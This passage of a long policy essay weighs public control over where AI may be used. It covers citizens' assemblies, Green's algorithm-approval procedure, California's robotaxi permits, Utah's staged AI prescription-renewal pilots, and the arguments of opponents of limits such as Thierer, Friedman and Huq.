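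Bogiatzis-Gibbons models the supervisor on the control branch proposed by Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted five branches of government instead of three. The control branch could impeach officials, audit agencies and impose corrective measures, and Taiwan still has a version of it, the Control Yuan. A similar branch for AI could, within fixed limits, stop the state from using a system, restrict where it runs or order changes to it. Since few countries will rewrite their constitutions for this, Bogiatzis-Gibbons would accept an agency whose board is appointed by the legislature and can be dismissed only for good cause. Such a body would mostly rule on particular systems, which is closer to system approval, while the legislature that writes the rules would keep authority over the domain.

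"Strong" control extends to private companies and gives a say to the people a system affects. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reasons that people develop themselves as equals through shared activities, so those who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should help control it. AI is changing who holds power in many of these activities, so the people affected should help decide what AI is for, including whether to allow it in a given sphere at all.

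Bogiatzis-Gibbons mainly wants the public to have regulatory control, which means deciding which uses to permit or prohibit. The public would not manage the technical work. In some places he adds tactical control over how people use a technology on site. For Amazon's warehouses, society could set broad rules on tracking workers, and workers' representatives could supervise the tracking in each building.

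In Bogiatzis-Gibbons's scheme, citizens' assemblies would make the largest decisions. These are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A national assembly would set the general purposes for which AI is acceptable, and a successor would meet at intervals to see whether the technology had changed enough to reopen the debate. Separate bodies would decide on important sectors such as policing or social care. The one for aged care might include older people, care home owners and staff, people who care for relatives at home, and perhaps some AI companies. He wants the decisions to be binding, because consultation without power can become a "cynical way of disposing of citizen concerns about technology". Amsterdam's Participation Council had no binding power when it told the city to end Smart Check, and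 the pilot went ahead.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons expects critics to say that the public doesn't know enough and that assemblies would stifle innovation. He answers that assembly members would judge values and question experts, and would not have to pick training data. The experts should represent competing views, or they will end up running the assembly. On innovation, he points out that states have balanced technical progress with human flourishing before. That is true of some technologies, but it doesn't show that an assembly would balance them well.

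### What citizens' juries have recommended

No assembly has yet had the binding power that Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes, but several have advised on where AI should be used. In Australia in 2023, a citizens' jury considered under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*). The organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and received 109 eligible replies. From these they drew 30 jurors who together matched the population in age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. They excluded anyone who worked in a clinical occupation or was directly involved in developing AI.

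The jurors worked online for 15 days, watching talks by four experts and sending them questions, and then met in Sydney for three days. They wrote the recommendations themselves, and each recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

An Australian citizens' jury on AI in health care made 15 recommendations for using it well, though it could have told hospitals to keep AI out of diagnosis. In one recommendation, the jurors asserted that all Australians have a right of access to AI in health care. They worried about AI errors, bias and the dehumanisation of care, and asked for a national charter and an independent body to govern its use. The effect on policy was modest. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two results: a consumer panel of 12 members, and an invitation for Stacy Carter, who led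 the research, to join a health AI taskforce in New South Wales.

In November 2025, a citizens' assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to discuss AI in general. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a label for work made by people. None of the proposals would close a domain to AI, but the members said that they found an "all-AI" world undesirable, that AI should not make decisions in their place, and that everyone should be free to choose whether to use it.

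These results count against the idea that ordinary people would close many domains to AI if asked, but they are weaker evidence about the domains where the arguments for closure are strongest. Diagnosis has a right answer, and a patient with cancer mostly wants the cancer found. Two earlier British juries considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. Carter and colleagues report that the jurors preferred accuracy only in the health scenarios, so they might also have been stricter about AI in a courtroom than in a clinic.

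The organisers also influence what an assembly concludes. The EPFL AI Center, a university research centre, ran and part-funded the Swiss assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. Members rated the process as highly neutral, but on average their view of AI became more favourable during the assembly. They may have learned more about AI, or the choice of speakers may have influenced them.

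### Who counts as affected

Bogiatzis-Gibbons admits that nobody can say exactly whom an AI system affects, or how much, and that the answer may change quickly. He thinks the answer is often intuitive, as in aged care, and would let groups contest their exclusion. Children and some vulnerable adults would take part as far as they could, and advocacy groups would otherwise represent them, though he warns that these groups have their own agendas.

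Once it is settled who takes part, someone must still decide how much each group's view counts, and whoever does so can determine the outcome. Suppose a care sector votes on whether to allow AI companions for residents. Of 100 residents, 60 are in favour, and of 300 staff and relatives, 100 are in favour. If everyone has one vote, the proposal fails by 240 votes to 160. If the residents' votes count for two-thirds of the total, because they are the ones who would live with the companions, it passes with 51%.

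Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, study such choices with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They treat deciding whether to build a system for a given use as the first of many collective decisions in AI development. They accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight, and suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could set the weights. But somebody has to choose that council. Elections face the same regress, which countries stop by accepting an existing constitution. Bogiatzis-Gibbons similarly bases his assemblies on the authority of nation-states.

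This leaves out foreigners, though a country's AI may affect them as much as it affects citizens. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks states are very unlikely to give them votes and proposes international forums to press governments to compromise. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity (Landemore 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*), but it would set the pace of AI development, not decide which domains to close to AI.

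AI may also affect the opinions that people bring to a vote. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that AI systems shape people so deeply that it no longer makes sense to look for the public's own preferences about them. The essay still concludes that careful regulation is possible and often desirable. Leaving the choice to consumers has the same problem, because the same systems shape what people buy.

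### Forbidding what some people want

One objection is that a majority might ban AI therapy that some adults want and would pay for. This objection is weaker where the state uses its own power. A defendant can't insist on being sentenced by an AI, just as she can't pick her judge, because the court sentences her on behalf of everyone.

For private uses of AI, Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies to the view, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, that the state should do little more than protect property. He argues that AI is poorly suited to absolute property rights because many people build it jointly, often with open-source parts and public subsidies, and sometimes from unjustly acquired data. This may be an adequate reply to a company that objects to losing a product, but not to a patient who wants to talk to a chatbot, because her claim is about her own life rather than who owns the software.

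A better reply draws on Winner's example of the tomato harvester, which harmed people who had no say in its adoption. If a minority choose chatbot therapy and insurers, finding it cheaper, stop paying for human therapists, then people who never agreed to the change lose something they valued. But a legislature could first require insurers to keep paying for human therapists, which would protect those people without stopping others from using chatbots. Justifying a ban would take evidence that such milder rules would fail, or that chatbot therapy harms the people who choose it.

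### Which domains to close

Winner argues that the decision is a public one, but he doesn't indicate what a legislature should decide. Bogiatzis-Gibbons goes a little further and says he thinks limits are most justified where a technology would deprive people of a safe physical environment or of the chance to take part in political and social life as equals. This standard is useful for judging warehouse tracking or police surveillance, but two reasonable legislatures could apply it to AI tutors and disagree.

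The other arguments do pick out domains, though not the same ones. The table applies them to four kinds of work.

| | Weizenbaum | Nemitz | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing offenders | Closed | Closed, because judges use discretion | AI may advise but not decide |
| Psychotherapy | Closed | Open to private providers unless a law forbids it | Mostly open, since a therapist rarely has power over a patient |
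| Reading scans | Open, if a person still cares for the patient | Open to private providers unless a law forbids it | Open |
| Calculating a tax bill | Open | Open once a law authorises it | Open, if an official answers for the result |

All three arguments rule out AI sentencing, and none rules out a lawful tax calculator. They lead to different conclusions about psychotherapy, and a legislature that wants to close it to AI on principle has to rely on Weizenbaum's premise that the work depends on human understanding, which McCarthy rejected. Scoring welfare claims is a hard case even under a single argument. If an official uses the score only to choose which files to open, a person still makes the decision, but an investigation is itself a burden, and the model's scores largely determine who bears it.

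## The case for opening domains one at a time, on evidence

A legislature that is unsure whether AI should score welfare claims can keep AI out until someone shows that a particular use is justified, allow that use on conditions, and end it if the results are bad. Most countries treat new medicines roughly this way. A company may not sell a drug until a regulator has seen trial results, and the regulator can later withdraw its approval.

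Under this approach, AI stays out of a domain unless someone produces good enough evidence for letting it in, so its critics don't have to prove that it would do harm. The approach won't satisfy people who object on principle, because evidence can still let AI in.

### Green's approval procedure

Green has worked out such a procedure for government agencies that want to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions. The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. In it, the agency checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. Green puts police use of facial recognition in this category.

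If the use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. A decision needs discretion when officials must balance conflicting goals in cases that are hard to classify in advance. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass tests of accuracy and fairness on the task itself, and outsiders must be able to examine its source code and training data. Higher stakes call for stricter tests. Green combines the two considerations like this:

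| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

The agency must also show that any human oversight it proposes will work. Researchers would first watch laypeople use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with practitioners such as caseworkers. The agency may go ahead only if the algorithm improves decisions and the people using it can do the checking expected of them. It also needs a plan for monitoring staff afterwards, for instance by recording when they overrule the algorithm and looking for racial disparities.

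Finally, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council then votes on the technology after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is weaker than the Cambridge procedure because the agency still makes the decision.

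Under Green's procedure, Amsterdam would have needed both evidence that caseworkers could catch Smart Check's mistakes and a council vote before the first live application. Only the procedure's red lines apply to a whole domain. Under the rest of it, each approval covers one system for one kind of decision, so a domain opens one approval at a time.

### Between human oversight and a general ban

Green rejects human oversight as the main safeguard partly because he thinks most of the evidence shows that people do it badly. He also thinks that a rule requiring oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt, and then lets the people who adopted it blame whoever was operating it. This second argument would hold even if people did oversight well.

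He gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies that supplied the system had more responsibility for its use than the detective did, but a policy of human oversight directs attention to the detective. More reliable checking would also make it harder for critics to argue that the police should not have the system at all.

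Green also thinks rejecting algorithms entirely would be unwise, because officials can be biased and inconsistent too. He would ban particular uses and make agencies justify the rest. He adds that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still look for other reforms.

The weakest part of the procedure is its test for discretion. Green assumes that algorithms follow predetermined rules and so can't adapt to unusual cases. That was a fair description of the risk scores he was studying in 2022, but a general-purpose model can read a whole case file and respond to its details. Anyone who wants to keep such a model out of discretionary decisions needs a different reason, such as that an accountable person should make those decisions.

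### Robotaxis in California

California has opened its roads to driverless cars in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

A safety driver oversees a self-driving car's individual decisions by watching what it does and taking over if it goes wrong. Companies must report these takeovers to the DMV every year, so this oversight protects people during testing and also produces evidence about whether the car is ready to drive alone. The evidence is imperfect because companies choose where to test, and a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one.

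In August 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire and transport officials objected. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had the company halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the stage where a person could correct each mistake. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi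 service in December 2024.

Waymo kept its permits. The commission let it expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, and in November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area across the San Francisco Bay Area and Southern California. The state had withdrawn Cruise's permission within about three weeks of a serious accident, without banning driverless cars in general. The dispute over what Cruise had disclosed also shows how much a regulator may depend on a company's own account of its failures.

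### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has begun opening part of medicine to AI in a similar way. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules to let companies test AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). One such rule lets only licensed clinicians renew prescriptions. In October 2025 the office waived it for the company Doctronic, whose AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

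The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks her prescription record and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer her to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

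For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each renewal after the AI has issued it. From then on, they review only 5–10% of renewals each month. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The state has since made similar agreements with other companies. Legion Health may use AI to renew some psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce set targets for how often doctors must agree with the AI, at more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes.

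| | Doctor approves before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of about 190 common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health: psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Weekly sample |

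After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents with Doctronic, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still approving every renewal before it was issued seven months after the launch.

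The state's doctors had little say in the decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and asked the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused the next day, pointing out that the board's role was advisory and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

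The board and the company disagree about how much discretion a renewal needs, which is the question Green would have an agency answer first. In its proposal, Doctronic describes renewals as largely routine and notes that clinicians often grant them without contact with the patient. The board considers each one a fresh clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Both could be right, if doctors ought to reassess patients at every renewal and often don't. In that case, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might improve on current practice, even if it falls short of the board's standard.

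Measured against Green's procedure, Utah has done more to gather evidence than to involve the public. The legislature authorised such experiments in general, but neither it nor the public voted on this one. The office has published the agreement and summaries of the results. The state also may not have had the authority to open this domain by itself. Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed about Nolla, says a state can waive only its own rules, and federal law may require approval too. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

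### What the doctors' reviews can show

Each early review protects one patient from a bad renewal and adds to the evidence on whether later patients need one. Reviewing individual decisions is therefore also a way to decide how far to open the domain, and the state plans to do less of it as the evidence improves.

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had disagreed with, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. At least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

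Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% target that Utah set for Legion, although the two systems handle different medicines. But that target may be too strict. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors disagree about one renewal in twenty, an AI as good as either would miss the target, unless the reviewers tended to defer to it. Asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer would reduce that tendency, and Green cites evidence that this improves people's decisions.

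The numbers are also too small to reveal rare but serious mistakes. If Legion's AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing none in the first 250 would be 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, and the chance of seeing none in all 1,250 would be about 29%. Doctronic's trial spreads its first 250 patients over about 190 medicines, so some medicines may go untested before the checks loosen. The agreement counts patients across all classes of medicine, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a stricter rule, with doctors reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class.

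### AI research as a domain

A government could apply the same approach to AI research done by AI. It is too late to keep AI out of the field altogether, because AI already writes most of the new code at several leading companies. But a government could still require approval before each much stronger model is used for this research.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

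The waiting period is the part most like a rule about a domain, because it would keep a finished model out of one kind of work. Unlike Utah's stages, it could end whether or not anyone had learned anything. Doctronic may move to lighter checks only once its system has proved consistently safe, and a waiting period would offer similar protection only if it could not end until the model had passed its tests. During that time, evaluators could have people check samples of the model's research, much as doctors check renewals. This would be harder than the doctors' job, because a flaw in a training method may not show until the next model is in use.

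### Approving models and approving uses

In 2026 the US government also began to control which new models companies could release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes this as a licensing system in practice.

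This control applies to models, regardless of how people later use them. Once the government has let a general-purpose model through, companies can build it into a therapy app or a tool for judges without asking again. Utah instead approves specific uses, so Doctronic's approval to renew prescriptions doesn't allow it to do anything else. A government worried about help with cyberattacks has good reason to examine the model, because that danger could arise anywhere. But the examination wouldn't establish whether AI should renew prescriptions. The American system also doesn't meet Green's requirement of publicity. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

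### Delay

Approval takes time, and people who would have benefited from the AI go without it in the meantime. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the medicine. Pavelle has a commercial interest in this claim, but even if he exaggerates, delaying a safe system for renewing prescriptions could lead to deaths.

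Public procedures can be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of a US air-quality standard that took three years to change one number and required officials to process 700,000 comments. An AI model might be obsolete before such a procedure ended.

Caputo suggests that agencies evaluate an AI system as a whole, reuse the evaluation across many decisions, and go through a new procedure only when the model changes materially. He is writing about agencies' own use of AI, but the idea would suit Doctronic too. After doctors found its system too cautious, Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The tuned system would differ from the one the doctors reviewed, and someone would have to decide whether it differed enough to restart the 250-patient review.

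Opening a domain in stages also shortens the wait, because some patients can use the system while the evidence comes in. Doctronic was serving patients within about three months of signing its agreement. Utah saved some time by skipping the public review that Green asks for, and the medical board complained about that omission.

### Capture of the approving body

Officials who approve AI may come to favour the companies they are supposed to judge. Utah's office has the job of removing regulatory barriers as well as protecting the public, and the doctors behind Doctronic's published figures work with the company. In California, one of the three commissioners who voted for Cruise and Waymo in August 2023 had been a lawyer at Cruise. Companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump,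 called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

Supporters can reply that the choice of institution matters. A legislature can give the power of approval to a body that has no duty to promote AI, and require evidence from evaluators whom the company doesn't pay. Utah has taken a step in this direction by starting an independent evaluation of Doctronic, and the state denies having any financial interest in the outcome. Green's final vote by an elected council is another safeguard, although companies can lobby councillors too.

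A captured approving body could do more harm than leaving the company to decide for itself, because official approval can reassure patients who would otherwise have been wary. Green makes much the same complaint about human oversight.

### Pilots that nobody reverses

Critics also suspect that a pilot always leads to more AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns that she has seen people accept one use of AI in health care and "pretty quickly" end up with far more than they had planned.

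Events in Utah give her some support. In April 2026 the state reassured the medical board that Doctronic's AI could not start patients on new medicines. By October, another company's AI was starting patients on new medicines for acne, although Doctronic had not finished its first 250 patients at the last report. The state approved two further health pilots at about the same time, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that all three could eventually operate without human review. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals.

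Still, officials do sometimes reverse a decision. California suspended Cruise, and Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its pilot failed. Utah has also tightened Doctronic's conditions by removing one medicine from the list and strengthening the requirements on patients' health records. But California acted because of a visible accident, and Amsterdam had set out to measure whether its model was better than caseworkers. A pilot that causes small harms or brings no benefit may continue because nobody has a strong reason to stop it.

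An expiry date deals with part of this problem, because someone has to decide whether to continue the pilot. Doctronic's agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. By the time such an agreement ends, though, many patients may depend on the service. Pavelle describes repeat use as "off the charts". The state can realistically let the waiver lapse only if enough doctors are still available to take the renewals back.

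## The case against public limits on where AI may be used

Utah required Doctronic's AI to satisfy reviewing doctors before it could work with less checking. Opponents of public limits would put the burden of proof on the state instead. They think a company should be free to offer AI in any field, and people free to use it, until somebody shows that it does serious harm. They hold this view for several reasons, and a reply to one often doesn't address the others.

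### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He opposed the precautionary principle, which holds back a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe, and thought that rules keep the best outcomes from happening when they are written to prevent the worst.

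Thierer's argument depends more on how little anyone can foresee than on optimism. A legislator who had to list the proper uses of the internet in 1995 would have left out most of what people now do with it. Thierer credits much of the internet's growth to the US government's decision in the 1990s to let private companies lead. He still wants the law to apply to AI, including damages awarded by courts and the rules against fraud and discrimination. He also accepts precaution where the harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

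David Collingridge described the main difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what needs changing, and by the time people know, changing it has become expensive. Thierer is right that nobody knows early on what needs changing, but his remedy of fixing problems later means making changes after they have become expensive. Damages, like appeals, also help only people who know that AI harmed them.

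In some fields, people need permission to work. Someone in Utah needs a licence to renew a prescription, so a permissionless rule there would give software more freedom than an unlicensed person has. Thierer's permissionless default fits a new kind of business better than medicine or sentencing.

### The right to compute

Montana wrote a version of this default into law in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. The act requires any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

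Under this test, Montana could ban chatbots from providing psychotherapy only if its lawyers showed that chatbots do serious harm and that a milder rule, such as a duty to refer suicidal users to a person, would not be enough. They might do so with good evidence, but they would struggle to defend a ban based only on Weizenbaum's belief that therapy requires human understanding, because no study could demonstrate it.

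The act is weaker than it sounds. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass a ban that overrides it, and in practice it mainly constrains agencies and local governments. It also protects only private use. In the same year, Montana's legislature restricted how the state's own agencies may use AI. The two laws are consistent because a state agency, such as a welfare office, has no freedom of its own to assert against the public.

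### When the machine decides better

Keeping AI out of a field can cause deaths if AI does the work better than people. In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, a 2018 commentary for the Niskanen Center think tank, Stapp pointed out that human drivers in the United States caused more than 37,000 deaths in 2016. He asked whether driverless cars must wait until they never kill anyone or only until they are safer than people. If they were a fifth safer and did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 740 deaths a year at the 2016 rate.

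The best-known evidence of this kind about a public decision comes from bail hearings in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied more than 750,000 bail decisions from that period. Judges had to predict whether a defendant would return to court if released, and the researchers trained an algorithm to make the same prediction from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

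Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used differences in leniency between judges who saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The algorithm's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

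In simulations, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. The judges jailed roughly 260 of every 1,000 defendants, so the second option would have spared about 110 of them. The researchers also found versions of the algorithm that kept most of the benefit without jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Anyone who would keep algorithms out of bail hearings on principle has to justify jailing those 110 people.

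Part of the answer is that the algorithm pursued only one goal. A judge may release a mother who is slightly more likely to miss court because her children depend on her, and this counts as a mistake in the simulation. The researchers recognised the problem and tested several other goals, but only those recorded in the data. The comparison also holds the law fixed, but laws can change. In 2020 New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, which kept many people out of jail without any prediction.

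Opponents of limits can also use the bail results to argue that requiring a person to check an AI's decisions sometimes makes them worse. If an algorithm is better than the average judge, letting judges overrule it may lose some of the benefit.

The law professor Aziz Huq went further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which argues against giving people a general right to have a human decide their case. He considered four possible grounds for such a right:

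- People might be more accurate, but often they aren't.
- The person concerned has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. But an agency can hear her before a machine decides, and the reasons officials give may not be the ones that moved them.
- A machine might treat her as a member of a group. Officials also generalise from past cases.
- Automated decisions might harm society more widely, but this depends on the system and does not support a right that covers all of them.

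Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision from a system that its designers have built and tested to respect due process, privacy and equality.

His argument is strong against an individual right to refuse AI everywhere. It is weaker against a legislature that closes one field to AI, because the public can reserve a power for people even if no defendant has a right to demand it. The argument also does not fully answer the point about answerability, since a judge whose stated reasons are rationalisations can still lose her office over them.

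### Professions that guard their own work

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that licensing mostly serves the people who already hold licences. He observed that the pressure for licensing usually came from members of the occupation rather than their customers, and that licensing kept newcomers out and prices up. A ban on AI in a profession would likewise keep out a new competitor. When Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, the state's association of social workers supported the ban.

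A North Carolina case shows that the suspicion can be justified. People without dental licences began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. The state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. Most of the dentists who had complained to the board were worried about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law.

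People who have no professional at all lose the most from such protection. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant facing eviction who can't get a lawyer may have to go to court with no advice if she can't use an AI, so an AI that is worse than a good lawyer could still help her.

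But a self-interested group can be right about a danger. In 2023, DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", dropped a plan to coach a defendant in traffic court after its founder said state bar officials had threatened to prosecute him. Although that looks like protectionism, the following year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of never having tested whether its service was as good as a lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Companies that sell AI, like the professions, have an interest in where AI is allowed.

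The argument from self-interest is therefore mostly about who should decide. It is a good reason to include tenants in the decision about whether AI may give legal advice, rather than leaving it to lawyers alone. It doesn't show that a legislature or a citizens' assembly should have no say. Unions are a slightly different case, because they are openly protecting jobs when they bargain for limits on AI, and the employer has to agree.

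Friedman's alternative was certification, under which the state says who is qualified but lets anyone practise. Under this system, a chatbot could offer therapy as long as it did not claim to be licensed. Certification suits customers who can judge quality, or at least recover from a bad choice, much better than it suits someone in a mental health crisis.

### One model for every field

In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that general-purpose models did not fit the risk categories in the EU's draft law, because their makers don't build them for a particular context and huge numbers of people use them. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted better regulation, not less, but opponents of limits can use their premise to argue that a law setting limits by domain regulates something that no longer exists.

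Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and that 1.9% of the messages they sampled concerned relationships and personal reflection. At that rate, about 340 million messages a week would fall into this category. Some resemble what a client tells a therapist, and others are requests for help with a birthday message. A law that closed therapy to AI would have to separate the two, and OpenAI might need to read private conversations to comply.

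Existing law deals with a similar problem by regulating roles. Anyone may tell a friend that her rash looks like eczema, but only a licensed clinician may prescribe for it. A legislature can forbid companies to sell AI as therapy, insurers to pay for AI therapy, or judges to use AI in sentencing, whichever model they use. Such rules work best when an institution such as a court makes the decision, because it has to follow the law and keeps records, and worst in private conversation. The argument is therefore a serious objection to barring AI from therapy but a very weak one to barring it from sentencing.

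### One federal rule or fifty state ones

In the United States, opposition to public limits now also involves the question of which government should set them. Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by passing a statute that overrides them, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that November Republican lawmakers were trying again to pre-empt state laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

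President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws would lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws.

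Someone who objects to having fifty sets of state rules could accept a single strict one, but someone who objects to strict rules would prefer to leave regulation to the states if most of them did nothing. The two groups therefore had reason to disagree about a draft bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have overridden state laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

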